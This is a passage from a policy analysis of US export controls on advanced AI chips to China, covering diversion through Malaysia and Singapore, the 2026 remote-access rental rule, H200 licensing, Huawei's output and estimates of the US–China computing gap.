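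Malaysia comes up repeatedly because it has many new data centres. In March 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Washington wanted to ensure that servers reached their data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship", Fortune (2025) reported. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, credited Malaysia with starting a crackdown but thought it needed American help. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Cotton (2025) proposed sharing information, helping Malaysia identify the real owners of its new data centres, and testing software that makes a chip harder to divert.

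Malaysia still lacked some of that information a year later. On 1 December 2026 Johari Abdul Ghani, now the trade minister, told parliament that he had asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that his officials were struggling to enforce the latest American rules because they had no proper records of the customers. Chorzempa and von Daniels had warned that American checks depend on foreign authorities, and Malaysia's enforcement also depends on information from Washington.

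### Megaspeed

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore that bought chips from Nvidia and was its business partner. The US Commerce and Justice departments are criminally investigating whether Megaspeed routed large quantities of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Singapore is investigating alleged false declarations about Megaspeed's server purchases, and whether servers that went to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere.

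Newsday reports that American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected Megaspeed's premises in 2025 and questioned an executive, but Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her. The inspection had the local cooperation that Chorzempa and von Daniels thought necessary. If Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, is right that the chips never entered Singapore, the inspectors could not have found them there.

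Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026. Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026) quoted Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, as saying the listing had "ZERO effect" on the company's purchases of Nvidia chips. McGuire's reading of the rule was that, because the chips are made in Taiwan, a listing covers them only if Commerce also applies the foreign direct product rule, which he said it had not done. He suggested that the department had either made a drafting error or weakened the listing on purpose, though he said he didn't know why it would do that.

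McGuire also thinks Washington should require licences for exports to whole countries instead of "playing whack-a-mole" with company listings, a comparison Chorzempa and von Daniels had also made. He acknowledged that a new licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia already closed part of the gap.

Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. It also said it would hire three compliance and security officers who report to Huang.

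### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can avoid smuggling chips by using them in other countries. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres, according to a Wall Street Journal report. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) said the government was checking the report. The Chinese AI company iFlytek, which was on the Entity List, had earlier rented access to Nvidia's A100 through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

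Export law had trouble covering remote access to computing power because no goods change hands. For nearly twenty years, US policy had been that providing cloud computing power did not count as an export, according to the legal news site Mondaq. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which still needed Senate approval. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the act would give BIS power over remote access.

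The rule BIS introduced that November regulates the hardware instead. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Officials review applications case by case. The rule exempts services that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

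Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance, the score BIS uses for individual chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 would reach the threshold. BIS counts data centres together only when they are linked and share work as a single system. A Chinese company could apparently still rent a few hundred H100s at each of several unconnected sites, although that would suit running finished AI models better than training a large one.

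The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. This comes close to the country-wide approach that McGuire prefers. The rule relies heavily on private firms to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The concern about complexity applies here too, since a cautious data centre operator may turn away lawful Chinese business rather than work out whether the rule covers it. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made "contestable" statements about whether earlier rental arrangements were legal.

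In his interview of 3 December, Chorzempa said Commerce had closed a loophole that let Chinese firms rent chips in Malaysia that Chinese companies did not own, and that firms relying on Nvidia chips had lost an option, according to EconoTimes. He also said that scrutiny of Nvidia had made tighter restrictions more likely, and that Commerce was under pressure over its enforcement and its efforts to stop diversion networks.

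Several signs point to that pressure. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) reported that Senator John Kennedy had called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about enforcement. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the department had lost technical expertise. Even the press release for the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

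The Malaysian route may not be completely closed, since BIS can still license large rentals and the rule doesn't cover smaller ones. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. How much computing power those companies lose will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

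## Whether the controls can slow Chinese AI

Closing the rental route takes computing power away from Chinese companies, but that is only the first step in slowing Chinese AI. Four possible effects are easy to confuse. Chinese companies may have fewer advanced chips, which shipment records and production estimates can show. AI development may cost them more, which can be seen in prices and in the amount of hardware a task needs. Chinese models may be weaker than they would have been without the controls, and only a comparison of models provides evidence of that. China's own chip industry may also grow more slowly, or faster, which can be judged by what its factories are able to make.

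None of these effects guarantees another. A company that pays three times the usual price for a server may still train a good model, and a country short of foreign chips has a stronger reason to build its own factories.

### Short-term denial and designing out

Chorzempa and von Daniels argue that a control works in the short term, while the buyer has no substitute for American technology. But over the long term, they argue, each use of a control also encourages other companies, inside and outside China, to design American parts out of their products, because it shows that those parts carry a legal risk.

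A buyer who fears a future ban may choose a machine with no American components over a similar one that has them, even if it is slightly worse. American technology could therefore lose customers even while it stays ahead. Chorzempa and von Daniels expect Washington to lose both leverage and information about China's strengths and weaknesses as China comes to depend less on American suppliers. They also pointed out in 2023 that American investors could still legally fund Chinese firms developing substitutes for goods that Americans could not export to them.

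The argument leaves open when the long-term harm would outweigh the short-term gain. It is also hard to test, because China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and only the extra effort that the controls provoked counts against them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) thinks this extra effort is small. In its view, Beijing already has a well-funded plan to replace foreign chips, which access to American chips would do little to weaken.

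In December 2026, Chorzempa said that closing the rental route could hurt China's AI capabilities in the short term, according to EconoTimes, which described the effect on China's own chip industry as an open question. He also said that Beijing wants to build its own AI technology, but Chinese firms need advanced chips now, both to develop AI and to spread it through the economy.

### DeepSeek's R1

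In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then among the best American models, on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it reported in a technical paper to have trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or eight weeks, and would have cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That sum left out earlier research and failed experiments.

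Critics of the controls concluded that scarcity had led Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. This is partly right, since DeepSeek's engineers put a lot of work into getting around the H800's slow links between chips.

Supporters of the controls drew the opposite lesson. They saw R1 as a consequence of a badly drawn rule, since Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit the October 2022 thresholds. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's low costs fitted an existing trend, and that companies would spend any savings on training stronger models, so the company with more chips would still have an advantage.

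DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), a report from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. R1 is good evidence that the early controls did not keep a Chinese company from building a strong model. It is much weaker evidence about the later rules, because it was trained on a type of chip that those rules cover.

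### The H20 and H200 decisions

The Hill's *Selling US-made AI chips to China sacrifices America’s global standing* recounts that the Trump administration barred sales of the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China, in April 2025, then promised licences again that July. Beijing then refused to let the H20 in. CFR judged the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" aimed at getting a better chip.

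On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200 and charge a 25 per cent fee. The H200 has about six times the H20's processing power. In January BIS replaced an effective presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce supply for American customers, that Chinese buyers screened their own users, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips.

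Companies applied to sell 3.4 million advanced chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,000, or about a quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) attributes the figures to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which released the records in November. They include chips from Nvidia's American rival AMD. The records mark the transactions as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so the figures don't show how many chips were delivered.

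Deliveries were far smaller. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in mid-July that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China. By August ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the internet company Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By November several large Chinese internet companies had about that many each. These figures put legal deliveries to the mainland in the tens of thousands.

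By then the Chinese government was the obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Chinese officials withheld permission for large imports. In July officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 in all. They wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference, which means running a finished model. This policy lets Chinese labs use American chips where they are hardest to replace and reserves a large market for Chinese chipmakers.

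The size of the Hong Kong stockpile is doubtful. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that on 17 November Colette Kress, who briefly replaced Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter. That sum would cover 600,000 chips only if each cost $4,000. At an assumed price of $30,000, it would cover 80,000. Earlier sales can't easily explain the difference, given what Kessler said in July.

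Legal shipments are only part of the supply. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That would be about a million chips if each uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking.

Prices still suggest a shortage. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remain banned, cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices are fairly direct evidence of higher development costs, although they are asking prices from one person familiar with the market.

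### Huawei's output and the case for selling

Much of the American dispute over the H200 was about whether a chip sold to China adds to the country's supply or replaces a Chinese chip.

CFR compared the total computing power that Huawei and Nvidia produce each year, multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each. It generously assumed that Huawei's output would rise from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's total came to about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and fell to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving much faster. Under Huawei's own plans, its 2026 chips would score lower on performance than its existing Ascend 910C. CFR suspects that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, is struggling to make good chips in quantity because export controls on equipment have kept it at the 7-nanometre generation.

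The US government expected Huawei to make 200,000 chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. TSMC had also made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. If Huawei was still using that stock in 2025, its sales overstated how many chips Chinese factories could make.

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, argued that imported chips would displace Chinese-made ones only after filling the demand that domestic factories cannot meet. As a hypothetical example, if Chinese companies want 2 million chips and domestic factories can make only 500,000, the first 1.5 million imports would displace none. The institute estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the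 AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The ranges are wide because they depend on Chinese demand and on how much American companies use a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic that only the newer chips support. Chinese labs with H200s could match American training systems at about 50 per cent extra cost.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) supported selling H200 chips to China. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that bans shield Chinese chipmakers from American competition, while sales would move money from Huawei to Nvidia, pay for research into the next generation of chips and keep Chinese AI companies reliant on American technology. ITIF opposed the 25 per cent fee on the sales because it thought the fee would reduce these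 benefits.

Both positions can be true over different periods. While factory capacity limits Huawei's output, each imported chip adds to China's total. Over several years, though, output depends on investment, and investors will put more into Chinese factories if they expect customers to be unable to buy foreign chips. The two sides also agree on chipmaking equipment. The Institute for Progress's production forecast assumes strong equipment controls, and ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) credits the Biden administration with getting Japan and the Netherlands to join them.

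The events of 2026 fit neither forecast well. Washington offered the chips and Beijing kept most of them out, so the sales added little to China's supply and took little business from Huawei. CFR's reading of the earlier H20 refusal as a bargaining move also looks weaker now that Beijing has kept out a much better chip. The Institute for Progress correctly expected Beijing to protect demand for domestic chips whatever Washington did. ITIF could reply that years of bans taught Beijing to distrust American supply, which is close to Chorzempa and von Daniels's argument about designing out.

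Chinese companies still want American hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the controls allow, worth over $35 billion at list prices, according to the Reuters report on the Hong Kong stockpile. But Huawei also expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026), from a newsletter hostile to the controls. Higher revenue does not show that Huawei's chips are catching up, and some of the increase could come from higher prices in a protected market rather than greater output.

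### Estimates of the computing gap to 2030

In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report from September, Wessner (2026) concludes, much as Chorzempa and von Daniels do, that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner would therefore combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment at home.

*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms under two scenarios. In one, President Trump makes deals that let Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers. In the other, the US government stops smuggling, enforces the limits on remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

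| Scenario | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip output | US lead in 2030, strong growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These ratios are lower than the Institute for Progress's 21 to 49 times mainly because Rhodium counts all the computing power each side can use, while the institute counted one year's production and assumed no exports or smuggling.

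If Chinese output grows at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in 2030. But if strict enforcement causes Chinese chipmaking to succeed, the US lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under a policy of deals with weak Chinese output. The United States would have gained only a few years of greater advantage. This trade-off, which Chorzempa and von Daniels described, depends on how much of China's growth in chipmaking the controls cause, which nobody has measured well.

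Rhodium thinks a muddled course between the two scenarios is most likely, with Beijing pursuing self-reliance throughout.

### From computing power to better models

A lead in computing power is different from a lead in models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the leading American ones by seven months on average since 2023. That estimate came before the H200 licences and the rental rule, so it does not reflect the effects of either. It also does not isolate the effect of chips, since American companies had a head start as well.

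More recent evidence is a forecast, reported by CNBC in November, that tighter access to Nvidia chips could widen the gap through 2027 if the United States also limits distillation, the training of one model on a stronger model's answers (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

Better designs, data and training methods let companies get more from the same hardware, which makes it even harder to infer the quality of models from the number of chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that this algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of the number of operations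 had typically been too high.

A company with 10,000 H200s could complete 10^26 operations in just under five months. An H200 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and this rough estimate assumes that the company gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer of 2026, so on this estimate even the small shipments that Beijing allowed were enough for one training run of that size.

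However, companies need chips for more than a single training run. They also use them to serve customers and try out new methods. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Kaplan likewise called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company short of chips can copy published methods, but it can test fewer ideas of its own.

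A simple model shows how a shortage of chips turns into a delay. Suppose two labs know the same methods and have fixed amounts of hardware, and better methods multiply the value of that hardware by g each year. If one lab has r times as much computing power, the other reaches the leader's present level after

delay in years = log(r) / log(g)

If g is 4, a sixteenfold disadvantage means a delay of two years. In Rhodium's scenario, strict enforcement doubles the American lead in 2027 from six times to twelve, which would add six months. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay if methods spread freely, but the delay could be much longer if the leading labs keep their methods secret.

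The value of such a delay depends on what happens during it. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* recounts a January 2026 argument by Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman that much depends on whether AI is heading towards superintelligence or a long plateau. If superintelligence is within reach and hard to copy, they favour tightening the controls as far as officials can enforce them. On a long plateau, China would have time to catch up, and the leverage the US loses when companies design out American technology would matter more.
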